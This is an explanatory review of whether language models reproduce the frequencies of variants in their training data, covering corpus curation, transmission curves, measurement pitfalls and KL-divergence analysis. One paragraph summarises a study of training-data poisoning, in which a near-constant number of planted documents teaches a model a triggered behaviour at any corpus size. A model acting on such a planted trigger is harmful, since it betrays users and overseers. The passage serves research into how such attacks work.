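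Sibilsky, Colleran and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expanding the understanding of majority-bias in children's social learning* that a child who chooses the pipe used by three children, rather than the one used by a single child, may be copying one of the four at random. They repeated the task with 270 children in Vanuatu, of whom 41% chose the three children's pipe, 46% the single child's and 13% the third. Among those who chose a pipe they had seen in use, 47% went with the three children, close to the half expected from copying demonstrations. But the children strongly favoured whichever pipe they saw first, and the researchers had varied the order, so this doesn't show that they were counting demonstrations. A language model in pretraining is like a learner who copies demonstrations, because the loss is summed over text and has no term for how many people wrote it.

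### How curation changes the shares

The relevant frequencies are those in the corpus the model is trained on, after its developers have removed some texts and repeated others. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents this process in unusual detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering out spam, adult content, documents of unsuitable length, excessive repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and passages repeated across pages left 9.7 billion.

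Deduplication counts each distinct text once, however many copies it has. Suppose 700 pages use A and 300 use B, but 400 of the A pages are copies of one press release. After deduplication, 301 pages use A and 300 use B, so a 70% majority becomes a nearly even split. Among near-copies, the Olmo 3 team kept the one crawled most recently, which favours the newer variant if a page's wording has changed.

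The team then sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. To choose the proportions, they trained many small models on different mixtures and predicted which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks. The chosen mixture greatly increased the share of science and software among web pages, and favoured Python over Java in code. The table compares the cleaned pool of text with the mixture used for pretraining.

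| Source | Share of the pool | Share of the training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |

Code grew from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion, which is possible only by repeating text. Within each web topic, the team also dropped the lowest-rated pages and repeated the highest-rated ones up to seven times. In the report's illustration, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. The ratings came from a program trained to recognise text resembling chatbot conversations and answers from a question-and-answer forum. A variant common in that kind of writing therefore gains a larger share of the training data, whatever its frequency on the web.

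In the press-release example, suppose that 30 of the 300 B pages receive the top rating and appear seven times each, while every other page appears once. B then has 480 pages to A's 301, or 61%, up from its original 30%. A model that copied this corpus exactly would look strongly biased towards B compared with the web.

Repetition changes the proportions of variants in the training data only when some texts are repeated more than others. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, the web text for the earlier OLMo 2 models came from the best-rated 10% of a deduplicated collection. The largest of these models was trained on the whole mixture one and a half times. Repeating the whole mixture leaves the proportions nearly unchanged, although models memorise repeated text more easily.

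Curation may have little effect on the frequency of some variants. C4 and RefinedWeb are filtered versions of Common Crawl, made by different teams three years apart, and Nayeem and Rafiei put American spelling at 75% in one and 77% in the other. Curation can change the frequency of variants tied to a topic or style, such as programming languages, by more.

A behaviour that makes up a tiny share of a corpus can still have a large effect in a particular context. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies planted documents that teach a model to behave in a chosen way when a trigger appears. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant for corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, even though the same number makes up a share about 43 times smaller in the largest corpus than in the smallest. The frequency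 of the behaviour after the trigger explains much of this. If the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, the planted behaviour follows it in nearly every case, however large the corpus is. Proportional copying then predicts a high probability of the behaviour after the trigger and almost no change elsewhere. This explains the probability that training pushes towards, but not how so few examples can bring a model close to it, which depends on how quickly models learn from rare examples.

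## How can a model be tested for conformist copying, and what have the tests found?

To test copying cleanly, a researcher sets the frequencies of the variants in advance, because in an existing corpus they depend on the context and on what the developers filtered out or repeated. The researcher takes a body of text and two interchangeable variants, A and B, and decides at random which one each passage will contain. The rest of the passage then gives no clue to the variant, so A has the same frequency in every context. The researcher makes several versions of the text that differ only in the share of A, trains a model from scratch on each, and measures the probability that each model gives to A in new passages. Plotting these probabilities against the shares of A gives the transmission curve.

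The table shows what three learners would do. The conformist learner follows the exponent formula with f = 1.5. The content-biased learner copies proportionally except that it multiplies the odds on A by 1.5.

| Share of A in the corpus | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional learner | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Conformist learner | 4% | 22% | 50% | 78% | 96% |
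| Learner with a content bias for A | 14% | 39% | 60% | 78% | 93% |

Swapping which variant is in the majority distinguishes conformist copying from content bias. When A has a 70% share, the conformist and the content-biased learner both give it 78%. When B has the 70% share, the conformist learner gives B 78%, but the content-biased learner gives it only 61%. The conformist learner gives the majority variant more than its share of the corpus, whichever variant that is, while the content-biased learner gives A more than its share in both cases. The 50/50 corpus is the best place to measure content bias because it has no majority to follow, but for the same reason it cannot reveal conformist copying.

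A learner may have both tendencies. To separate them, one can plot log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, instead of probabilities. The exponent formula then becomes a straight line,

log-odds after learning = f × log-odds before learning + b,

where b is the content bias. A slope above 1 means conformist copying and a slope below 1 means anti-conformist copying, whatever the value of b.

### How a proportional model can pass for a biased one

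Many published tests record only which variant a model ranks higher, so they cannot distinguish conformist from proportional copying. If variant A appears in 51% of passages and B in the rest, a proportional model gives A a probability of 0.51. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, then answers A every time. A hundred A's in a hundred answers therefore show only that the model gives A a higher probability than B.

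Differences in answer length can also distort the results. A perfectly fitted model gives an answer of any length a probability equal to its frequency, but an imperfect model loses some probability to stray alternatives at every token. If it loses 5% each time, a ten-token answer keeps 60% of its probability and a twelve-token answer keeps 54%. Two equally common answers of these lengths would then appear to be split 53 to 47. Comparing only answers of equal length removes the problem.

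A subtler error arises when one of the competing answers can take many forms. Suppose that half the solutions to a kind of problem are correct and the other half contain an error with N possible forms, none more likely than the others. A proportional model gives the correct answer 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N. With N = 12, the correct answer is twelve times as probable as any single error, so it wins every pairwise comparison although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred:

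share of the correct answer = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors).

One of Krestnikov's experiments shows how much the choice of measure matters. Krestnikov trained small models, with 3.5 million parameters, on mathematical problems, half solved correctly and half solved with a wrong rule, then varied the number of wrong rules. The rule for each incorrectly solved problem was chosen at random.

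| Number of wrong rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in which the correct answer beat a wrong one | 47% | 79% | 83% | 86% | 90% |
| Correct answer's share of the probability | 47.9% | 47.8% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 38.7% |

A second wrong rule raised the correct answer's winning rate by 32 points but did not change its share. The winning rate then kept rising as the share fell.

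Pooling can also mislead, and it played a large part in the dispute over S-shaped curves. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, simulated populations of 100 individuals, each using one of two variants. In one version, everybody always copied the same preferred variant when they met it, but copied the other only a fifth of the time. Pooling a thousand runs produced an S-shaped curve, even though nobody compared how common the two variants were.

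Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, reproduced the S-shaped curve and then separated the runs by the preferred variant. Each set gave a straight line, one with a slope of 1 and the other with a slope of 0.2. Every run began at 50/50, and the preferred variant then became more common. Pooling the runs joined the two lines into an S, because nearly all the data for A above one half came from runs that favoured A, and nearly all the data below it came from runs that favoured B.

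In *Reply to 'Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission'* (2018), Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues accept this explanation but point out that field studies pool their data too. They also argue that researchers have to rule out copying from a small set of leaders, which can produce an S-curve in small populations. They conclude that population patterns are better for ruling out a way of learning than for proving one.

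Measuring language models on an existing corpus carries the same risk. An experimenter might plot a model's probabilities for several hundred pairs of spellings against their frequencies. If writers and the model are both biased towards the easier spelling, that spelling will usually be in the majority already, and the model's extra bias towards it will look like an exaggeration of majorities. Swapping the variants in the training text breaks the link between ease and frequency. Experimenters can also read a language model's probabilities directly, whereas field biologists have to infer them from the choices of a group.

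A learner can exaggerate a majority without comparing how many individuals use each variant. Eriksson, Cownden and Strimling (2017), in *Social learning may lead to population level conformity*, model learners who observe one individual at a time and adjust x, their own probability of using variant A rather than B. When a learner sees A, x rises by a small step whose size depends on x, and when it sees B, its probability of using B rises by the same rule.

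| Step after seeing A, in proportion to | Where x tends when A is at 70% | Type of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | 70% | proportional |
| x(1 − x) | 100% | conformist |
| (1 − x)² | about 60% | anti-conformist |

The 60% in the last row holds for very small steps, when the upward and downward pushes balance at odds equal to the square root of the odds in the data. A small gradient step on the cross-entropy loss belongs in the first group. It changes x roughly in proportion to x(1 − x)², and the upward and downward pushes cancel at 70%, as in the earlier gradient calculation. Learning from one passage at a time therefore does not guarantee proportional copying in general, but it does produce it with this loss.

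### Do people and neural networks regularise?

Linguists have studied the same question under the name of regularisation, which means that a learner's output varies less than the input. Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, review the experiments and propose measuring regularisation as a fall in entropy. In a study by Hudson Kam and Newport, adults learned an invented language in which each noun appeared with its main determiner (a word like "the") 60% of the time. Other determiners shared the remaining 40% equally. Learners used the main determiner with 70% of nouns when there were two other determiners, and with nearly 90% when there were sixteen.

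Ferdinand and colleagues connect this growing regularisation with memory, suggesting that people have trouble retrieving rare forms. The exponent formula gives similar figures with no change in the learner. At f = 1.5, a main determiner at 60% rises to 72% against two competitors at 20% each, and to 88% against sixteen at 2.5% each. A constant conformist tendency would therefore look like growing regularisation when the remaining 40% is split among more competitors.

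But the tendency varies across tasks. In an experiment by Gardner, people guessed which of several lights would flash next. When two lights flashed in a ratio of 60 to 40 or 70 to 30, their guesses matched the ratio. With three lights, they chose the most common one more often than it flashed. Ferdinand and colleagues taught 512 adults either which words name an object or which marbles come out of a container, for one item or for six. Learners regularised more with six items than with one, and more with words than with marbles. Their memory of the frequencies also changed with the task, but they lost the variation when they produced their answers.

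Regularisation and conformist copying overlap, but a learner can reduce entropy without favouring the majority. A learner that saw variant A 70% of the time and then used it 10% of the time would reduce entropy from 0.611 to 0.325 nats by exaggerating the minority. Entropy within each noun also falls if a learner ties each variant to particular nouns, even when the overall proportions stay the same.

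Whether copying is classified as conformist can depend on what is counted, as an experiment with invented nouns shows. People learned nine nouns, some of which took the regular ending "-ka" while the others each had a unique ending. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) repeated the experiment with two OpenAI chat models, which received the examples in their prompt.

| Use of "-ka" | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
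|---|---|---|
| Share of the nouns | 56% | 33% |
| Share of the occurrences | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

The children are strongly conformist if we count nouns, since they used the regular ending 92% of the time when 56% of nouns took it, and 17% of the time when 33% did. But the regular ending made up 59% of occurrences in the second condition, so by that count the children turned a majority into a minority, which is the reverse of conformity. o3-mini came within three points of the ending's share of occurrences in both conditions, while GPT-4o used the ending far less than either count would predict. Both models had been trained further after pretraining and were learning from a prompt, so these results show that a network can match proportions, but they don't show what pretraining does.

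Older experiments trained networks directly. *Are we there yet?* (2019) trained networks to form English past tenses, and in the vast majority of cases they put more than 98% of the probability on a single form. This does not by itself show conformity, because most real verbs have only one past tense, so the frequencies in the training data were also close to 100%. *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability* (2021) used an invented language whose speakers dropped each grammatical marker 10% of the time. The researchers expected the networks to abandon the markers or use them more consistently as they learned from one another, but the language became unintelligible before any regularisation appeared.

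### Evidence from trained models

Models trained on ordinary text provide indirect evidence, chiefly through calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that cross-entropy training should leave a base model calibrated, because a simple rescaling would otherwise reduce its loss. Take any group of answers that has a total frequency P in the data and a total probability Q under the model. Multiply the model's probability for each of them by a number s and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss changes by

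−P ln s + ln(1 − Q + sQ),

and the slope of this expression at s = 1 is Q − P. If Q is too high, a value of s slightly below 1 lowers the loss, and if Q is too low, a value slightly above 1 does. Only Q = P leaves nothing to gain. Training needs very little flexibility to make such a correction, so the argument asks much less of a model than an exact fit in every context.

Kalai and colleagues apply the argument only to texts whose probability under the model exceeds a certain threshold. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass their test, so passing it does not show that a model copies each variant in proportion to its frequency. Their evidence is a set of histograms from GPT-4, whose base model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions probabilities close to the rates at which those answers were right.

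Good calibration on examinations is weaker evidence for proportional copying than it might appear, because the histograms compare the model with an answer key and not with its corpus. If 70% of the passages on each of a thousand questions gave the right answer, a proportional model would give that answer a probability of 0.70 on every question. The answer would be right every time, so the histogram would show a badly underconfident model. A model could also agree with the answer key without copying proportionally, by giving reliable passages more weight than their number warrants. Good calibration makes large exaggeration of majorities unlikely but does not rule out moderate exaggeration.

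One test for conformist copying compares the entropy of a model's own text with its loss on real text, which can be done without knowing the variants' true frequencies. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports earlier work in which the two matched at the beginning of a text, after which the entropy of the generated text rose. Conformity would have lowered the entropy. The paper attributes the rise to errors that accumulate as the model continues from its own output.

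A third test compares a model's probabilities with people's guesses. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares the Pythia models, a family of base models trained on one public corpus, with at least a hundred people's answers to each of 3,085 unfinished sentences. The best-matching model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people chose. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often said "hive", while the model's first choice was "swarm". Scoring only the answers that people had given did not remove the shortfall.

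The human answers may not match Pythia's training frequencies, because it learned from written documents rather than from volunteers completing short sentences. Nobody knows how often "hive" would follow these words in its corpus. If the frequencies did match, the model would be strongly anti-conformist. The larger models ranked people's answers more accurately, which suggests that a better fit closes some of the gap between the models' answers and people's.

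In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) gave models data that show proportions directly, using 55 passages with about 40 people's guesses at each next word. They compared sets of probabilities by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets and runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. Two groups of people differed by 0.443 on this scale, because small groups rarely agree exactly.

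| Distance from people's guesses | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| After training on the passages themselves | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| After training on the most common guess only | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| After training on all the guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |

Training on all the guesses brought both models closer to people's proportions, as the derivation from cross-entropy predicts. But training GPT-2 on only the majority guess brought it almost as close. A total distance can therefore fail to distinguish a model that has learned the proportions from one that has learned to favour the majority.

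*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), a study of the verbs "may" and "must", comes closer to a natural swap test. In general English, "may" expresses possibility ("it may rain") in 83% of cases, and "must" expresses obligation or a similar meaning ("you must leave") in 84%. In a corpus of speech to children the majorities are reversed, with "may" expressing permission in 56% of cases and "must" expressing inference in 65%. The study found that next-word prediction models trained on general text favoured the senses that are common there, but models trained on speech to children did not consistently show the opposite preference.

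A content bias for certain senses could explain this, but so could errors in the frequencies. The researchers took them from earlier counts of other corpora, not from the text each model was trained on, and a majority as slim as 56% might not hold in that text. The comparison also shows only which sense a model favours, not by how much, so even a complete reversal would have been compatible with every transmission curve that rises through the middle.

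### Correct and incorrect solutions at equal frequency

Krestnikov's main experiments control the frequencies. Each corpus contains 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and each problem appears twice, once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one. In the random condition, the error varies unpredictably between problems. For example, the correct answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, but the wrong derivation might give 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, one false rule applies to every problem of a type, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which would give 2x + 5 here.

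Each problem occurs once with each solution, so a proportional model gives the correct answer exactly 50% on the measure that adds up all possible errors. Krestnikov trained transformers, the standard design for language models, at four sizes, with four random starting points for each condition. The table gives the averages.

| | 3.5 million parameters | 12 million | 26 million | 86 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
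| Random errors: share of the correct answer | 18.6% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | 65.5% | 76.0% | 80.3% | 77.6% |
| Random errors: problems in which the correct answer wins | 71.7% | 84.1% | 89.2% | 87.4% |
| One false rule: share of the correct answer | 43.5% | 45.8% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| One false rule, answers of equal length | 46.7% | 48.3% | 48.1% | 49.3% |
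| No errors in the corpus: share of the correct answer | 64.1% | 93.2% | 97.3% | 99.7% |

Against the false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. It was slightly below 50%, mostly because the false answers were on average 0.58 tokens shorter, and the gap was smaller among answers of equal length. Against random errors, the correct answer was at 59.0% at 86 million parameters, an actual advantage of nine points. The pairwise measures put that advantage at 28 and 37 points, three to four times too high.

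The last row is a check on the measure. Its models were trained on a corpus with no errors, so the correct answer should have received 100% of the probability. It nearly did at 86 million parameters, but at 3.5 million parameters, more than a third went to answers that never appeared in the corpus. This is an effect of limited capacity, which the next section discusses. The 18.6% in the first row is therefore not evidence that small models favour errors.

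The leak explains only part of the shortfall at the middle sizes, where the shares against random errors are 18 and 6 points below 50% but the measured leaks are only 7 and 3 points. Krestnikov ran the check on a different set of problems, with 18 possible answers to each, and could not run it on the main corpus. The leak varies a good deal. A clean model of 86 million parameters kept 81% on problems that were not in its training data. A model that cannot do the arithmetic also spreads its probability, whether or not it has any preference between right and wrong.

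An independent corpus, in which each text gives either a correct or a wrong solution, supports the figure at the largest of these sizes. The correct answer held 59.4% against random errors at 86 million parameters, and the advantage was already present at 12 million. Krestnikov extended the comparison from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters with a more recent model design, Qwen3. On new problems with answers of equal length, the correct answer held 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against one false rule. With the older design at 413 million parameters, the correct answer held only 51.2% against random errors, so the design may contribute to the advantage.

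These 50/50 corpora cannot show conformist copying because they have no majority. The advantage of correct answers over random errors must come from some other property of the answers. That property seems to be predictability, and the false-rule condition shows that it is not truth. One rule gives the correct answer to every problem of its type, so each example helps with all the others, whereas each random error has to be learned separately.

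A further experiment varied only how predictable the errors were. Krestnikov scored the models against one fixed list of about 17.5 possible errors per problem and changed how the corpus picked an error from the list. When the last digit of a visible number determined the choice, a rule that a model can learn, the correct answer's share fell to between 43 and 45% at all five model sizes from 418 million parameters up. When the choice was random or followed a formula the models failed to learn, the share stayed between 53 and 57%.

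The correct answer remained more probable than the error used in the corpus, with 64 to 72% of the probability when only those two were compared. Some of the lost probability must therefore have gone to listed errors that were not used for that problem in the corpus. The fall below 50% may reflect a shift towards the false system or only less certainty about the arithmetic, and the saved data are not enough to tell which.

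The paper is a single-author preprint, and its first version claimed more. Krestnikov had proposed that training works like compression, so that a false system should lose more probability the longer its description is. Two experiments seemed to confirm this until the errors were summed. In the experiment with several wrong rules, the summed measure showed no gain for the correct answer. In the other, a false rule added one of L fixed numbers to the first product in a derivation. As L rose from 1 to 64, the share of the correct answer against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8%, but its share against all the errors that the rule could have produced fell from 55.6 to 51.3%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the compression claim, along with the claims that models disfavour correct answers when the errors follow one rule and that the advantage over random errors exists at every size.

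One result in the revised version, where a consistent false rule did worse than the correct one, is still unexplained. With L = 1 the false rule always adds the same number, so it is perfectly consistent, yet the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The answers were practically equal in length, so length does not explain the gap. The false rule makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the rest of the derivation correct, but nobody has tested whether that matters.

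It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to ordinary text. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, either consistently, with "France" becoming "Japan" everywhere, or at random. The original paragraph beat the consistent replacement in 46 to 49% of comparisons, about the rate expected without any bias. The summed measure did not work for random replacement because it had to add up some 2,800 possible names, and even a clean model with 86 million parameters gave the correct name only 5.6% of the total.

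### When one side is the majority

A test for conformist copying needs variants that occur at unequal frequencies. One of Krestnikov's experiments, at 86 million parameters, put one, two or four random errors beside each correct solution. A model that copied in proportion to frequency would then give the correct answer 50%, 33.3% or 20% of the time, respectively.

| Random errors per problem | 1 | 2 | 4 |
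|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the correct answer under proportional copying | 50% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Measured share | 56.3% | 44.9% | 36.1% |
| Measured share, answers of equal length | 57.3% | 40.9% | 31.4% |

If all errors count as a single variant, "wrong", they were the majority in the two right-hand columns. A conformist model would have given them more than their proportion, but they got less. In log-odds, the three measured shares lie close to a line with a slope of about 0.6, or 0.8 for answers of equal length, while conformist copying needs a slope above 1. If each error counts as a separate variant, every answer to a given problem occurs once, so there is no majority. Either way, the correct answer kept its advantage when errors outnumbered correct answers four to one, as it would under a content bias. The estimate rests on two models per column, and Krestnikov claims only that the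 advantage does not shrink with more errors.

The corpora with one false rule would make a better test, because only two answers compete. Krestnikov varied the proportion of false solutions in these corpora, using a model with 3.5 million parameters. When the false rule supplied 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the solutions, the model favoured the false answer in 53%, 72%, 85% and 90% of problems, respectively. These results are shares of problems, not probabilities, so they can't be read as a conformist curve. A perfectly proportional model trained on the 60% corpus would give the false answer a probability of 0.60 on every problem, and so would favour it in 100% of them.

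A model whose probabilities scatter around the proportional value could produce the observed 72%. If the log-odds on the false answer average 0.405, which corresponds to 60%, and vary between problems with a standard deviation of about 0.7, then they are above zero on 72% of problems. A steeper curve with more scatter, or a flatter one with less, would give the same number. The rates therefore show that the models respond to frequency, but not whether they exaggerate it.

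On this evidence, the advantage of correct answers over random errors is a content bias towards what the model can predict. The shortfalls in the smallest models are largely a failure to fit the data, and the gaps between models and human guesses arise because the models were compared with people whose answers they never learned. None of these results shows conformist copying by a pretrained model, although adults learning invented languages do exaggerate majorities. But all of these tests would have missed a mild tendency. With f = 1.1, a variant at 80% would rise only to 82.1%. For models with at least 12 million parameters trained on Krestnikov's independent 50/50 corpus, the share of the correct answer against one false rule had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points across starting points. Training models of those sizes on the 60, 70 and 80% corpora and measuring the shares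 of probability should therefore be precise enough to detect a shift of two percentage points.

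## What does a model do with minority variants when it cannot fit its corpus?

When Krestnikov trained very small models on an error-free corpus, they still gave more than a third of their probability to answers that never appeared in it. The proof that the loss is lowest when probabilities equal frequencies assumes that a model can set its probabilities freely in every context. A model with too few parameters has to compromise between contexts, and cross-entropy training leads to compromises that are, on average, too spread out. This doesn't always help minority variants, and some of them lose most of their share in the contexts where they are the usual choice.

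### Two directions of divergence

For data that are 70% A and 30% B, and a model that gives A a probability of q, the two directions of the KL divergence are

forward KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/q) + 0.3 ln(0.3/(1 − q)) and

reverse KL = q ln(q/0.7) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.3).

| Model's probability for A | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
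| 0.90 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 0.99 | 0.778 | 0.309 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.357 |

The forward and reverse divergences barely differ when the model gives A a probability near 0.70, but the gap grows as the model drops B. A model that never produces B has an infinite forward divergence but a reverse divergence of only 0.357 nats, because the reverse divergence averages over the model's own outputs, which never include B. The reverse divergence is infinite when a model gives any probability to something that the data never contain. The forward divergence rises in that case only because the real variants lose probability. Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

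The two directions share an optimum, and Zucchet and Linderman show that they also lead to nearly the same training steps when the model starts close to the data's frequencies. The model must be close in relative terms for every token. If a variant has a frequency of 0.1% and the model gives it 0.01%, the model is wrong by a factor of ten, but this adds only 0.0014 nats to the forward divergence in that context. The average gap can therefore be small even when the errors on rare variants are large, and the two directions disagree most on those variants.

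Pretraining can only minimize the forward divergence, because computing the reverse divergence requires the true probability of each output the model generates, and a corpus contains only examples of what people wrote. The reverse divergence can be used when a second model acts as teacher and supplies the probabilities, as in some forms of post-training.

### Why an underfitted model is too uncertain

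For a limited model, Zucchet and Linderman prove an exact result about forward KL. It holds at a stationary point, where no small change in the parameters lowers the loss any further, to a first approximation:

average entropy of the model = average entropy of the data + average forward KL.

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss, so a fully trained model's average entropy on its training data equals its loss, even if it fits the data badly.

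The proof uses a single adjustment that almost any language model can make, which is to multiply all its scores by the same number. Let z be a token's score, p its frequency in the data and q the model's probability for it. Softmax makes the logarithm of q equal to z minus a constant, ln Z, which is the same for every token in the context. In one context, then,

loss = −Σ pz + ln Z and

entropy of the model = −Σ qz + ln Z,

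where the sums run over all tokens. The loss minus the entropy is Σ qz − Σ pz. This is also the slope of the loss when one multiplies every score by a number just above 1. At a stationary point that slope must average zero over the contexts, because otherwise a slight rescaling of the model's last layer would lower the loss. The average loss and the average entropy are therefore equal.

Shrinking the scores of a model that was overconfident on average would reduce its loss, so training would shrink them. Training cannot remove all of the misfit, so the model's entropy exceeds the data's by exactly the amount that remains. Among fully trained models, those with higher loss have higher entropy.

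Zucchet and Linderman show the difference between the directions with a toy language model. Each context is a fixed random list of 128 numbers, which a table of weights shared by all contexts converts into scores for 64 tokens. Each context has its own target distribution, some concentrated on a single token and others spread over as many as sixteen. With 128 contexts or fewer, the shared table could match every target exactly. The simulations use between 192 and 67,584 contexts, so the difficulty of fitting them all ranges from slight to severe.

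With few contexts, both forward and reverse KL bring the model's entropy almost exactly to that of its targets. As contexts are added, forward KL always leaves the model's entropy too high, and reverse KL usually leaves it too low. But reverse KL leaves it too high once there are very many contexts or the targets are very spread out. Reverse KL penalises outputs that are improbable in the data and rewards entropy. When the targets are nearly even, no output is much less probable than any other, so the reward for entropy dominates.

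For targets close to an even spread, the toy model keeps a fraction of the unevenness equal to the length of the list divided by the number of contexts, where unevenness is how far the entropy falls below its maximum. With 128 numbers and 2,048 contexts, that is one sixteenth. The toy model's compromise is nearly even because the favoured tokens differ at random between contexts. Where contexts share a majority, the compromise favours that majority.

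Zucchet and Linderman then tested the identity on real language models, which developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion, averaging over about two million tokens for each. Entropy and loss matched closely in both families, and both were lower in larger models. After further training on example conversations, entropy and loss still matched on conversations but no longer on the pretraining data, so the result describes a model only on the kind of text it was last trained on.

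They conclude that pretrained models tend to give probability to continuations outside the data instead of giving too much to tokens that are already probable. The identity does imply that, on average, models don't give too much to already probable tokens. The claim about continuations outside the data is more of an interpretation, because the identity fixes the amount of excess entropy but not where it goes. It might go to continuations that never occur, as in Krestnikov's error-free corpus, or to real variants in the wrong contexts.

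### When the model cannot tell two communities apart

Suppose a corpus comes from two communities. Community 1 writes 90% of the text and uses variant A 95% of the time. Community 2 writes the other 10% and uses A only 20% of the time, so its usual form is B. A's share of the whole corpus is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 87.5%. A model with enough capacity would use other features of the text to recognise the community. A model too limited to do so gives A the same probability in both communities, and its loss is lowest when that probability is 0.875.

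| | Community 1 | Community 2 | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share in the data | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Model's probability for A | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Entropy of the data (nats) | 0.199 | 0.500 | 0.229 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.032 | 1.190 | 0.148 |
| Entropy of the data + forward KL | 0.231 | 1.690 | 0.377 |
| Entropy of the model | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.377 |

The model reproduces A's overall share exactly, so a test that compared only overall shares would find proportional copying. But the model does not preserve the smaller community's convention of using B. When it continues a text by community 2, it uses B 12.5% of the time, while the community uses B 80% of the time.

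The entropy identity holds for the whole corpus, where 0.229 + 0.148 = 0.377, but not for either community separately. The model's predictions are much less certain than the writers' choices in community 1's texts, but more certain in community 2's, where they also favour the wrong variant. Community 1 has nine times the weight, so the predictions are still too uncertain on average. An average over contexts can therefore hide overconfidence in a particular context, and minority contexts affect the average least.

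According to Zucchet and Linderman, the identity would hold in every context if the model could rescale its scores in each one without affecting the others. The model in this example cannot do this because it cannot distinguish the two communities' texts. Their conclusion that models do not over-predict probable tokens concerns tokens that are probable in the context at hand, so it does not cover A in community 2. A is common in the corpus but rare in that community, where the model assigns it a probability more than four times its frequency.

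A researcher could easily mistake this pattern for a strong content bias for A. Plotting the model's log-odds on A against those of each community would give a flat line at ln 7, or 1.95, so f would be 0 and b would be 1.95 in the log-odds formula. A swap test would rule out content bias, because the model would favour B just as strongly if the two communities exchanged conventions.

Minimising forward KL makes a model match A's overall share exactly if its last layer has an adjustable constant for each token, as the toy model's does. As in the earlier gradient calculation, the gradient for A's constant is zero only when A's predicted total over the corpus equals its actual total. This holds however badly the model fits individual contexts. Under reverse KL, the best single probability for the two communities comes from averaging their log-odds on A, weighted by their share of the text. This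 gives 92.5%, five points above A's actual share, so a model trained on reverse KL would exaggerate the majority overall as well as erasing the minority's convention.

Real models fall between full recognition and none. If the model recognised community 2 in half of its passages, it would give A a probability of 20% in those and 91% everywhere else. It would then use B in 44% of its continuations of community 2's texts, compared with the community's own 80%, although the overall share of A would still be 87.5%. T5 and GPT-2 behaved somewhat like this in the spelling tests of Nielsen and colleagues, where their predictions moved towards the mostly American average when ten neutral words followed a British spelling.

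*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that more ambiguous next-token distributions are harder for language models to learn, and traces this to the models' architecture. The effect appears in synthetic tests and in models trained on real text. If the finding is right, a limited model will do worst where many variants are in use, which is also where it could lose the most variety.

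### When the model loses the link between two parts

Many variants have more than one part. Suppose that 70% of writers use A1 and later A2, that the other 30% use B1 and B2, and that nobody mixes the two. The pairs could be conventions for spelling and punctuation, or two accounts of the same event that disagree on both the date and the place. A model that learns how common each part is, but not that they go together, chooses each part separately:

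A1A2: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

B1B2: 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

A1B2 or B1A2: 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%.

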